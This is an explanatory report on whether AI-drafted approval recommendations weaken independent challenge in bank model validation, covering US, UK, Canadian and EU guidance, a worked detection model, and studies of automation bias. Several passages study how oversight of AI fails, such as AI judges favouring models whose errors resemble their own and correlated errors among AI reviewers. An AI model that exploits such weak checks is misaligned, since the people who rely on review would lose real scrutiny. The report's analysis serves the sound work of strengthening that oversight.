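# Automation bias in bank model validation: do AI-generated approval recommendations weaken independent challenge?

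## Model validation, the duty of independent challenge, and where an AI recommendation enters

Model validation is the checking of a bank's quantitative models by specialists who did not build them. Before a bank lends money based on a new credit model, a validator tests the model, records its weaknesses and says whether the bank may use it, and for which customers. US supervisors have published guidance on this work since at least 2000. They expect a validator to argue with the developer, the person or team that built the model, as well as do technical checks. The validator should have enough knowledge, independence and standing to get the model changed. Supervisors call this effective challenge.

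Some banks now use AI to read the developer's evidence and draft the validation report, and a tool that can draft the report can also recommend whether to approve the model. The validator would then see the AI's recommendation before making a decision. Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether bank validators still challenge the model independently in that situation, so the evidence comes from similar work, such as auditing and scientific peer review. How far it applies to bank validation depends on what validators do and when in that work they see the AI's recommendation.

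### What a bank model is and how it can fail

For fifteen years US banks organised this work around the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that carried it. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value securities, measure risk and work out how much capital they need.

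A credit scorecard is one of the simplest models. It gives an applicant points for facts such as income, time in the current job and past missed payments, and adds them up. The developer sets the points by fitting them to past loans, so that each total corresponds to an estimated probability of default. In the usual version, the total is a rescaled logarithm of the odds of repayment, so a fixed number of extra points doubles those odds anywhere on the scale. The bank lends to applicants who score above a cut-off it chooses.

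The Federal Reserve and OCC traced model risk to two main causes. A model can contain errors in its theory, data, arithmetic or code, or a bank can misuse a model that works as designed, typically by applying it to customers or market conditions it was not built for.

A hypothetical case shows the second kind of trouble. A bank has made personal loans through its branches for years and has recently begun to lend online. Its developer fits a new scorecard to 50,000 past loans, 45,000 from branches and 5,000 from the website. The bank wants to use the scorecard for both, and it expects most of its growth to come from the website. Even if the developer did everything competently, the scorecard may mostly describe branch borrowers.

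### How a validation runs

A validation starts when the developer submits a file containing the model's purpose, a description of the data and the choice of variables, the code, and the results of the developer's own tests. Under the 2011 standard, someone unfamiliar with the model should be able to understand from this file how the model works, what it assumes and what its limits are.

The validator then asks whether the design makes sense, which supervisors call conceptual soundness. Much of this work is close reading. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) describe the checks in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, drawing on their experience of managing model risk in banks. The validator checks whether incomes are missing from the data and how the developer filled any gaps, whether any credit scores fall outside the possible range, whether an extreme value is a typing error or a rich customer,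 and whether a higher income moves the score in the expected direction. For the invented scorecard, the difficult question is whether 5,000 online loans can represent future online customers. The developer can supply facts on this, but the Federal Reserve and OCC warned against treating a developer as an objective source or as the only source.

The validator separately checks the implementation, to see whether the system that will score real applicants does what the document describes. This involves tracing the data feeds, testing the code and confirming that only approved people can change it. A good design still fails if the live system reads monthly income where the developer meant annual income.

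Outcome tests come next, comparing the model's estimates with what happened. The main one is back-testing, on loans from a period that the developer did not use to build the model. Suppose the bank has 10,000 such loans. The scorecard predicted 401 defaults and 422 borrowers defaulted. Chance could easily produce that gap, so the scorecard passes. The validator then splits the loans by where they came from. Among 9,000 branch borrowers, the scorecard predicted 351 defaults and 342 occurred. Among 1,000 online borrowers, it predicted 50 and 80 occurred. If the true default rate online were 5%, the count would seldom exceed the mid-60s by chance. The scorecard badly understates risk for the customers the bank hopes to win, and the overall figure doesn't show this. To think of making that split, the validator has to have read the sampling section and worried about it. Sudjianto and Zhang support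 this approach when they write that validation should look for the root causes of possible failure as well as for technical soundness.

The validator writes up each weakness as a finding, usually with a severity rating and a required fix, and then gives a verdict. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the developer resolves them. The bank should reject a model whose deficiencies are too severe to fix. In practice there are roughly three verdicts: approve, approve with conditions, or reject. An executive or a committee grants the formal approval. The bank then monitors the model for as long as it is in use, because customers and markets change. If the model itself changes significantly, it must be validated again.

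Banks commonly group the people involved into three lines of defence. The Federal Reserve and OCC set out the same roles in 2011 without using the phrase. The business unit that owns the model and its developers form the first line and are accountable for how the model performs. Validators belong to the second line, the risk-control staff, who have authority to restrict a model's use. Internal audit is the third line. Auditors check, without repeating the validation, that it took place on time and under the bank's policies, and that the validators had the competence, standing and incentives to find and report faults.

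This division of labour relies heavily on the validator, who is often the last person with the technical knowledge to examine the model in detail before it affects customers. An auditor who reviews the invented file will see a back-test, a set of findings and a signature, and the file may look complete even if the validator never thought of splitting the loans.

### Effective challenge in 2011 and since April 2026

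The Federal Reserve and OCC made "effective challenge" the guiding principle of their 2011 guidance. They defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes, and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives improve when challengers are separate from developers and when pay and culture reward criticism. Competence is the technical skill to analyse the model. Influence means that challenge leads to action, and the agencies suggested that a practical sign of it is a record of cases in which a bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of a validation.

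Examiners long treated this guidance as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is shorter and looser. It still includes effective challenge, which now requires people with appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing to effect change.

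The 2026 definition replaces incentives with independence. In 2011 the agencies suggested tying validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased their reviews were. The 2026 guidance omits this suggestion, though it does mention misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a conflict of interest to manage. The omission matters for AI-assisted review because a validator who receives a competent-looking draft saves hours by agreeing with it. Expertise and a separate reporting line don't remove that incentive to agree.

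The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Smaller banks with unusually heavy or complex model use may still find the guidance relevant. The agencies also state that failure to comply with it will not bring supervisory criticism. In a footnote, however, they say they can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

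The Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Orrick reads this as playing down the independence of validators, and it does compared with the 2011 guidance, which covered reporting lines and pay in detail. But the 2011 guidance also stated that independence "is not an end in itself" and that actions and outcomes were the test of it, so the change is smaller than it looks. Where AI is involved, a supervisor who takes the rigour standard seriously could even find it more demanding than the structural one. It is harder for a bank to show that a validator thought hard about a model after reading an AI's verdict on it than to produce an organisation chart in which validators report to nobody in the lending business.

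The 2011 guidance asked banks to track overrides, cases in which staff used their own judgment to ignore, alter or reverse a model's output, and to study the results. Orrick lists override analysis among the topics that the agencies no longer discuss in detail. Banks have an obvious reason to keep a similar log of when validators depart from an AI's proposed verdict and which of them proves right, but SR 26-2 does not prompt them to do so.

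### The scorecard is in scope and the AI reviewer is not

In a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with some autonomy) from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for these tools. The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

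When a bank uses a language-model tool to validate a scorecard, the guidance covers the scorecard, which is a statistical model, but not the tool that reads the scorecard's file, drafts the findings and proposes the verdict. If the bank had instead trained a conventional statistical classifier to estimate the severity of findings, that classifier could well count as a model and need validating itself.

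The exclusion removes only the tool from what a bank should validate under this guidance. The principle of effective challenge still applies to the scorecard. If a validator signs whatever the tool proposes, nobody with expertise and independence has challenged the scorecard, and the bank has fallen short of sound practice on a model that is plainly in scope. But the guidance gives neither the bank nor its examiner a way to tell whether this has happened. It covers the validator's independence from the developer but does not discuss independence from the AI tool.

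The agencies' treatment of outside consultants is a partial analogy. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC allowed banks to hire outsiders for validation work if a designated person inside the bank could understand and evaluate the results. SR 26-2 softens this condition, describing proper oversight of external resources as sound practice. A cautious bank could apply the 2011 condition to its AI tool, though the guidance does not require it.

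Supervisors have begun to address the gap. When the OCC issued the guidance to its banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026), it announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. By June, examiners were asking banks in routine examinations about their use of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. On 4 November, the OCC announced a framework on AI for its examiners in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence.

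The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic tools that SR 26-2 leaves out, and one of its sixteen components concerns internal audit and independent challenge. The OCC (2026) ties the strength of controls to the consequences of a tool's failure, regardless of its technical sophistication. For example, it suggests that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start payments could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Tying controls to consequences weighs against classing a validation tool as low-risk, although a bank could easily read the example as permission to do so because the tool drafts an internal report. If the draft wrongly recommends approval and the validator accepts it, the bank uses a faulty scorecard to price or refuse thousands of loans.

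The framework also relies on having a human in the loop. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), defines this as review and approval before anyone uses an output or carries out an action. A validator who reads an AI-drafted report and signs it meets that definition, but the definition doesn't address how carefully the validator reviews the report, which is the concern with automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more generally that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. It notes that product interfaces and policies include instructions to review and double-check AI output but provide almost none of the means to do so, and it argues that long use of such systems erodes the skills that checking requires. It is a position paper that draws on other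 people's research and reports no new test, so it gives a reason to look for evidence on validators but does not provide that evidence.

Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks and sets no enforceable standards. The OCC discloses that it used AI to help prepare the framework, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union

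The British counterpart is *SS1/23* (2023), a statement of expectations from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect on 17 May 2024 and covers firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Independent validation is the fourth of its five principles and, according to the National Law Review's summary, is meant to provide effective challenge to the development and use of models. The principles apply to every type of model that informs business decisions, "regardless of technology", and the published summary contains no equivalent of the American exclusion for generative AI. It is therefore harder for a British bank than for an American one to argue that its validation tool falls outside *SS1/23*, provided the tool counts as a model. The PRA has revised the statement since 2023,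 and in November 2026 its Rulebook entry directed readers to a newer version.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, and it will apply to banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies from 1 May 2027. The Canadian law firm Torkin Manes explains in *OSFI’s New Guideline for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Management* that the guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. Each model receives a risk rating, which determines how deeply the institution reviews it and how senior its approver must be, according to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. If a Canadian bank puts its validation tool on the list of models, the tool gets its own rating and approver. Nothing in SR 26-2 comes as close to treating a validation tool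 as something that itself needs review.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is a binding law on AI systems across all industries, and its Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically, and can decide to disregard the output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, so the invented scorecard may well be high-risk if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The list has no entry for a tool that reviews the scorecard's file, so on a plain reading Article 14 does not cover one. The law would therefore protect the loan officer who uses the scorecard against over-reliance, but not the validator who cleared it for use. As of December 2026, the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

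### Four things a tool can hand to a validator

"AI-assisted validation" can mean very different things, and it helps to go back to the invented file and ask what exactly the tool produces.

The AI tool may gather evidence. It reads the developer's document and returns a table, with page references, of what the developer wrote about the data, the variables and the known limitations. One row, for example, lists 45,000 branch loans and 5,000 online loans. The validator can open the page and confirm the numbers in a minute, but still has to work out why they matter.

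The tool may produce test results, such as a back-test showing 401 predicted defaults against 422 actual ones, which is within tolerance. The result is correct, but it depends on which comparison someone chose to make. If the tool chose it, the validator may never learn that the loans could have been split another way. Rerunning the calculation would not reveal this, because it would only confirm the figure.

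Draft findings also contain judgment. The tool writes that the development data include few online applicants, rates the severity as moderate, and proposes monitoring online defaults quarterly. The weakness is real and the paragraph reads well, but a validator who had seen 80 defaults where the scorecard predicted 50 might have rated the severity as high and told the developer to refit the scorecard.

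Finally, the tool may produce an approval recommendation, such as "approve with conditions". The validator can't check this as quickly as a page reference. The only real test is to weigh the whole file again and see whether they reach the same answer, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

An AI tool can bias a validator even when it only gathers evidence. Had the tool's table left out the row on online loans, it would have steered the validator towards approval without recommending it, and a missing row is harder to notice than a doubtful verdict. The closer the tool's output is to a verdict, the more of the validator's own reasoning it replaces, and the more the validator must redo to disagree on good grounds. If a bank says it uses AI in validation but keeps the verdict for humans, an outsider learns less than the bank may think, because the tool could still be producing something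 close to a verdict, such as a severity rating on each draft finding.

### Names for the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and to give too little weight to evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. A validator makes a commission error by acting on automated advice that is wrong, and an omission error by missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. In the invented file, the validator makes a commission error by signing when the tool recommends approval with conditions, even though the figures for online defaults are in the report. The validator makes an omission error by seeing a satisfactory overall back-test and never splitting the loans.

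Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen value or verdict on a person's final judgment. A validator who would have written "high" without a draft reads "moderate" in the draft, thinks it a little lenient, and settles on "moderate to high". A colleague's draft can have the same effect as an AI's. Anchoring is easy to overlook because the validator can still sincerely disagree with the draft, and the file will show that the validator changed the rating.

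Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. It means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine than it would get from a person. Suppose the tool had split the loans and rated the weakness as severe, and the validator had dismissed the finding because software produced it. The bank would be no better off than with a validator who accepts everything the tool recommends.

A count of how often validators disagree with a tool is weak evidence of whether they rely on it too much or too little. Researchers call it over-reliance when a person accepts wrong AI advice but would have judged correctly alone, and under-reliance when a person rejects or ignores correct advice. Identifying either requires knowing the right answer, and identifying over-reliance also requires knowing what the validator would have concluded without the tool. An ordinary validation file contains neither.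 It holds a recommendation and the validator's signed agreement, whether the validator spent two days testing the scorecard or ten minutes reading the draft.

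## Theory: how a recommendation can raise accuracy and still weaken challenge

Automation researchers have proposed several reasons why a validator might review a model less thoroughly after seeing an AI-generated recommendation. Much of their work concerns pilots, clinicians and laboratory volunteers, so it can explain how a bank validator might come to defer to the recommendation, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

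### Why a validator might stop challenging

The best-developed explanation is about attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is the tendency to monitor a usually reliable system too little. They concluded that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they would for a validator with four models due this month and a tool that was right about the last thirty. Both experts and novices showed complacency, and simple practice did not remove it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. The competition for attention probably also occurs in banks, but the effects may differ in size because a validator has weeks to read a file, while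 a pilot may have seconds.

Anchoring can affect even a validator who is paying full attention. Psychologists often describe it as a weighted average:

final judgment = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

Here w is 0 for a person who ignores the advice and 1 for a person who adopts it fully. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In a statistical model of the final answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate 0.55. The average error fell, but laboratories also need to know whether the percentage exceeds 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. On that question, experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times in 560 after seeing a wrong AI estimate,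 and from a wrong answer to a right one only 29 times after seeing a correct estimate. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 switches may be ordinary inconsistency. Model validators can also move a severity rating part of the way towards an AI's recommendation, but an approval decision leaves less room for compromise.

The effort of checking a verdict is another reason to defer. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) suggests that people with a heavy workload may stop tracking how well a system performs and rely on their earlier opinion of it, because new information does not seem worth the effort. This is a conjecture, since participants in the experiment had only one task. If it holds for validators, someone who learned to trust a tool on credit scorecards might keep trusting it on a fraud model that it handles badly.

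Validators can also come to treat the tool as responsible for the decision. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance, stop looking for confirming evidence and perhaps transfer responsibility for the decision to the machine. The effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, and the equivalent advice in a bank is "approve". A recommendation to reject has to name a fault that the validator can inspect, but an approval gives the validator nothing specific to check. Developers, validators, a committee and internal audit already share responsibility for a bank model, and using the tool spreads it further, to something that nobody can discipline.

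Fear of blame may also discourage challenge. A validator who wrongly objects to a model that the AI approved visibly delays a product launch, while one who accepts a bad approval may hear nothing for a year or more, until borrowers default, and can then point out that the tool missed the fault too. No measurements from validators support this argument from incentives, and blame could instead encourage challenge, because a supervisor who finds an obvious fault in a signed report will question the person who signed it. The effect depends on which mistakes a bank notices and punishes, so it matters that US supervisors dropped their advice on validators' pay and appraisals in 2026.

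### The case for deferring

Deferring to the tool can still be reasonable. Suppose that a validator working alone catches 70% of material faults, the tool catches 80%, and both object to sound models equally often. A validator who always copies the tool's verdict will let through fewer faulty models than one who never uses it, without holding up more sound ones. A bank that insisted on unaided judgment would therefore miss more faults. Validation exists to keep bad models out of use, and the 2011 guidance treated independence as a means to that end.

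Research on advice also suggests that people often listen too little. Rosbach and colleagues cite a benchmark that says giving well-meant, independent advice about half the weight is generally rational. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging them halves the variance of the error. A more accurate adviser deserves more than half the weight. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, and the pathologists' 44% is also below half. Their weighting therefore shows that the AI influenced them, but it isn't enough to show bias. Even the influence of wrong estimates is hard to interpret, because someone who can't tell good advice from bad will sensibly give some weight to both.

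*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) reports that people often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, possibly because they expect machines to be flawless. It also reports that people rely on flawed aids to save mental effort, so it gives some support to both sides. A validator who trusts the tool with routine checks may spend the saved hours on a harder question, such as whether the scorecard suits online borrowers.

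Agreement does not prove bias either, because most models are sound and two competent reviewers working independently would approve most of them.

This is a good argument for using the tool and sometimes deferring to it, but a weaker one for deferring routinely. The validator has to know that the tool's assessment of the model in hand is more accurate than their own, and banks find this out slowly because loans take time to default. The argument also compares the tool with the validator, although the bank pays for both and could benefit from both.

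### A hundred models, ten of them faulty

A worked example shows what is at stake when a bank has both. Imagine 100 models, of which 10 have a material fault. The validator alone catches a share h = 0.70 of the faults, and the AI catches a = 0.80. Each also objects wrongly to 10% of the 90 sound models. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that the faults the AI misses are no harder for the validator than any others. If both form a view before either sees the other's, the models fall on average into these groups:

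| Who objects | Faulty models | Sound models | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5.6 | 0.9 | 86% |
| Only the AI | 2.4 | 8.1 | 23% |
| Only the validator | 1.4 | 8.1 | 15% |
| Neither | 0.6 | 72.9 | 1% |

The two reviewers agree on 80 of the 100 models even though neither defers to the other. So an 80% agreement rate between a bank's validators and the tool would not be enough on its own to suspect the validators of copying it.

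Now suppose the validator sees the AI's verdict before deciding. Let d be the share of their own objections that they drop after an AI "approve", and let u be the share of the AI's objections that they dismiss after seeing no fault themselves.

The AI objects to a share a of the faulty models. The validator also sees the fault in h of these, and the objection stands. In the remaining 1 − h the validator sees nothing wrong, and a share 1 − u of the AI's objections survives. The AI approves the other 1 − a of the faulty models. The validator sees the fault in h of those and keeps a share 1 − d of the objections. Adding the parts gives the share of faults that the bank stops:

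detection = a[h + (1 − h)(1 − u)] + (1 − a)h(1 − d)

The same expression can be rearranged to start from what the validator achieves alone:

detection = h + a(1 − h)(1 − u) − (1 − a)hd

With the numbers above, that equals 0.70 + 0.24(1 − u) − 0.14d. The AI can add at most 24 percentage points by catching faults the validator missed, and deference to its approvals can subtract at most 14.

If the validator never defers and never dismisses (u = d = 0), an objection from either reviewer stops a model and the pair catches 94% of faults. If the validator drops half of the objections that the AI's approval contradicts (d = 0.5), detection falls to 87%. At d = 1 it falls to 80%, the AI's own rate, so the validator adds nothing. If the validator also dismisses every AI objection that they can't see for themselves (u = d = 1), a model is stopped only if both object, and the pair catches 56%, which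 is worse than either reviewer alone.

When d = 0.5, detection rises from 70% before the bank buys the tool to 87% afterwards, so the purchase is a success. But the validator has dropped half of the objections that only the validator could have raised. A before-and-after comparison cannot reveal this loss, because the AI's contribution more than offsets it.

The formula holds h fixed, which is optimistic. A validator who makes an omission error after reading a clean draft has no objection to drop, but the effect on detection is the same as if they had dropped one. If attention and anchoring effects cut the validator's catch rate on AI-approved models from 0.70 to 0.35, detection is again 87%, even if the validator defends every objection they think of.

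The value of a matters even more, and 0.80 is only an assumption. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 scientific manuscripts and asked AI models to review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told in one extra sentence to verify the content. Manuscripts differ from validation files, and a tool built for banks may do far better. But with a = 0.22 in the formula, the pair catches 77% of faults if the validator keeps every objection and 49% if the validator drops half. Deference that did little harm with a good tool would leave the bank catching well below the 70% of faults it caught before.

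### What false objections cost

Stopping a model whenever either reviewer objects also stops more sound models. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of sound models, at least one objects to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The bank would hold up about 17 of its 90 sound models, instead of the 9 that the validator alone would have held up.

The table also shows that a validator has good reason to back down when the AI recommends approval. Without the tool, 7 of the validator's 16 objections (44%) concern faulty models. When the AI recommends approval, the validator's objection is right only 15% of the time, so the validator is correct to become less sure of it.

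Whether to drop the objection depends on how much harm each mistake does. Keeping all such objections catches 1.4 more faulty models and delays 8.1 more sound ones, so it is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than about 5.8 times as much harm as a false objection. In validation it often should, because many objections begin as a request for another test, such as a back-test on online loans alone, which may take a day, while an undetected fault can misprice thousands of loans.

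Blame may lead the validator to weigh errors differently from the bank. Suppose a missed fault costs the bank ten times as much as a false objection, so the bank wants the validator to persist. If the validator would ordinarily bear blame in the same proportion, the validator persists too. But if the AI's approval lets the validator shed half the blame for a missed fault, the validator's ratio falls from ten to five. This is below 5.8, so it becomes sensible for the validator to sign, even though the evidence about the model and the validator's competence have not changed.

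False objections also affect u. When the AI objects and the validator sees no fault, the AI is right in 23% of cases. A validator who investigates ten such objections and finds eight unfounded may start dismissing the rest without reading them. Researchers have studied this habit in auditors.

### When both reviewers miss the same faults

The 94% detection rate assumed that the validator's errors were independent of the AI's. Suppose instead that the validator still catches 70% of faulty models overall but only 35% of those the AI misses. Of the 10 faulty models, the AI catches 8. The validator catches 7, but on average 6.3 of these are among the AI's 8, so the validator adds 0.7 instead of 1.4. Detection falls from 94% to 87%, even though the validator never defers to the AI.

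These are correlated errors, and from outside they look the same as the errors of a validator who drops half of their objections. Encouraging the validator to stand firm would recover the 7 points lost to deference, but it would not help here, because the validator has no further objections to make. A validator and an AI tool could easily make the same errors, because they read the same file, which the developer wrote. If the developer reports only an overall back-test, both may accept it.

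Nobody appears to have measured how far validators and AI tools share their errors. There is much more evidence on errors shared between language models, which matters directly when a bank uses one AI to check another. In the example, the correlation between the two reviewers' errors is about 0.38, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of models and ρ their average correlation. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent voters would have been right more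 than 99.9% of the time.

Better models do not seem to solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after allowing for common developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that newer models also share errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were asked to choose the better of two responses. They were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Across all the leading models tested, pairs from different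 companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another. A bank that buys its second AI reviewer from a different company may therefore gain little independence.

Taking a majority vote across more models can lose correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote discarded correct minority answers, just as a bank discards a lone objection if it rejects a model under validation only when both reviewers object.

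Some of this correlation may come from the tests themselves. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory study, lists flawed questions among possible reasons why models from different companies give the same confident wrong answers. When the answer key is wrong, good models all appear to make the same error. This distorts the figures most for accurate models, because they make few real errors. These tasks also had fixed answers, whereas a reviewer of a validation file must decide what to look for. The figures are good reason to doubt that two AI reviewers are independent, but they don't measure how much the errors of a bank's own two reviewers would overlap.

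The overlap could be greatest when an AI has helped to write the material under review. A developer might use a language model to draft the scorecard's documentation, and the validation tool might run on the same model or a closely related one. If the draft leaves out defaults by channel, the tool may not look for them either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

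Results are more mixed when models review their own work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming tasks. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its own programs, it repaired three and broke three, so its pass rate stayed at 91.4%. GPT-5.5 improved its own pass rate from 71.6% to 84.5%. Review by a different model helped only when that model was also a good reviewer: Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's pass rate further, to 89.7%, but GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's to 82.8%.

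In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in software, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. The gain is useful, but two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well, so it may have come more from the outside model's ability than from its being different. Song also acknowledges gaps in the records of the same-model reviews. Read cautiously, the results suggest that a separate model is worth trying, but that a bank should test it on faults the bank has planted before counting it as a second safeguard.

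Errors can also be correlated across banks. If several banks buy the same vendor's validation tool, all of them could miss the kinds of fault it overlooks. The nearest evidence is a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 firms filling the same job each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75 to the power of 20, or 0.3%. Those firms chose their models separately, and a shared vendor would remove that source of variety. However, the simulation had no human reviewers. Validators at different banks would bring different experience to a file, but that protects the banking system only to the extent that they act on it after reading "approve".

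## Controlled experiments: what happens when the recommendation is wrong

Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether people follow bad advice by deliberately giving them wrong recommendations, first in simulated cockpits and later in experiments with doctors, army cadets and online workers. Wrong advice nearly always misleads some participants. The share it misleads varies greatly, partly because researchers measure it in different ways.

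### Simulated cockpits

The best-known early experiment is by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who published it in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Across the flights, 100 events required a button press. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

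Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports these omission error rates as 41% and 3%. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65%, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

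On average the students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain this result. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, which fits the idea that people hand over responsibility along with the work.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. As in the example of the hundred models, a tool can improve overall results even when the people using it miss problems they would have caught alone.

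In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested three remedies. Neither working in pairs nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made a difference to either kind of error. Training affected only how many wrong instructions people followed.

Professional pilots were vulnerable too. On a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, according to Aviation Today, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Validators may likewise be sincere but wrong when they say that they always check the tool's recommendation against the file.

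### Separating bias from ordinary influence

To learn what people would have concluded without advice, researchers can use a comparison group that works alone. They can also record each person's own answer, show them the advice and ask again. This gives four cases of interest:

| Own answer | AI advice | Final answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted bad advice |
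| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice helped |

The first row is the usual measure of automation bias in medicine. For numerical judgments, researchers also calculate the weight given to the advice, w in the earlier anchoring formula. A validator who expects 8% of online borrowers to default, reads the tool's estimate of 5% and settles on 6% has moved two-thirds of the way to the tool's estimate, so w is about 0.67. As with the pathologists, this weight shows influence but isn't enough to show bias. People asked for an answer first may also defend it, so these studies could understate what happens when the recommendation comes first.

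*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Using a different denominator can change these rates a great deal.

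These figures understate the problem. Each person had five easier rounds, about four in nine of them with AI advice, which gives roughly 1,560 advised rounds for the public. The reported total is 1,592, so the denominator seems to include every round with AI advice, even those where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, their model predicted that the public would follow it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%.

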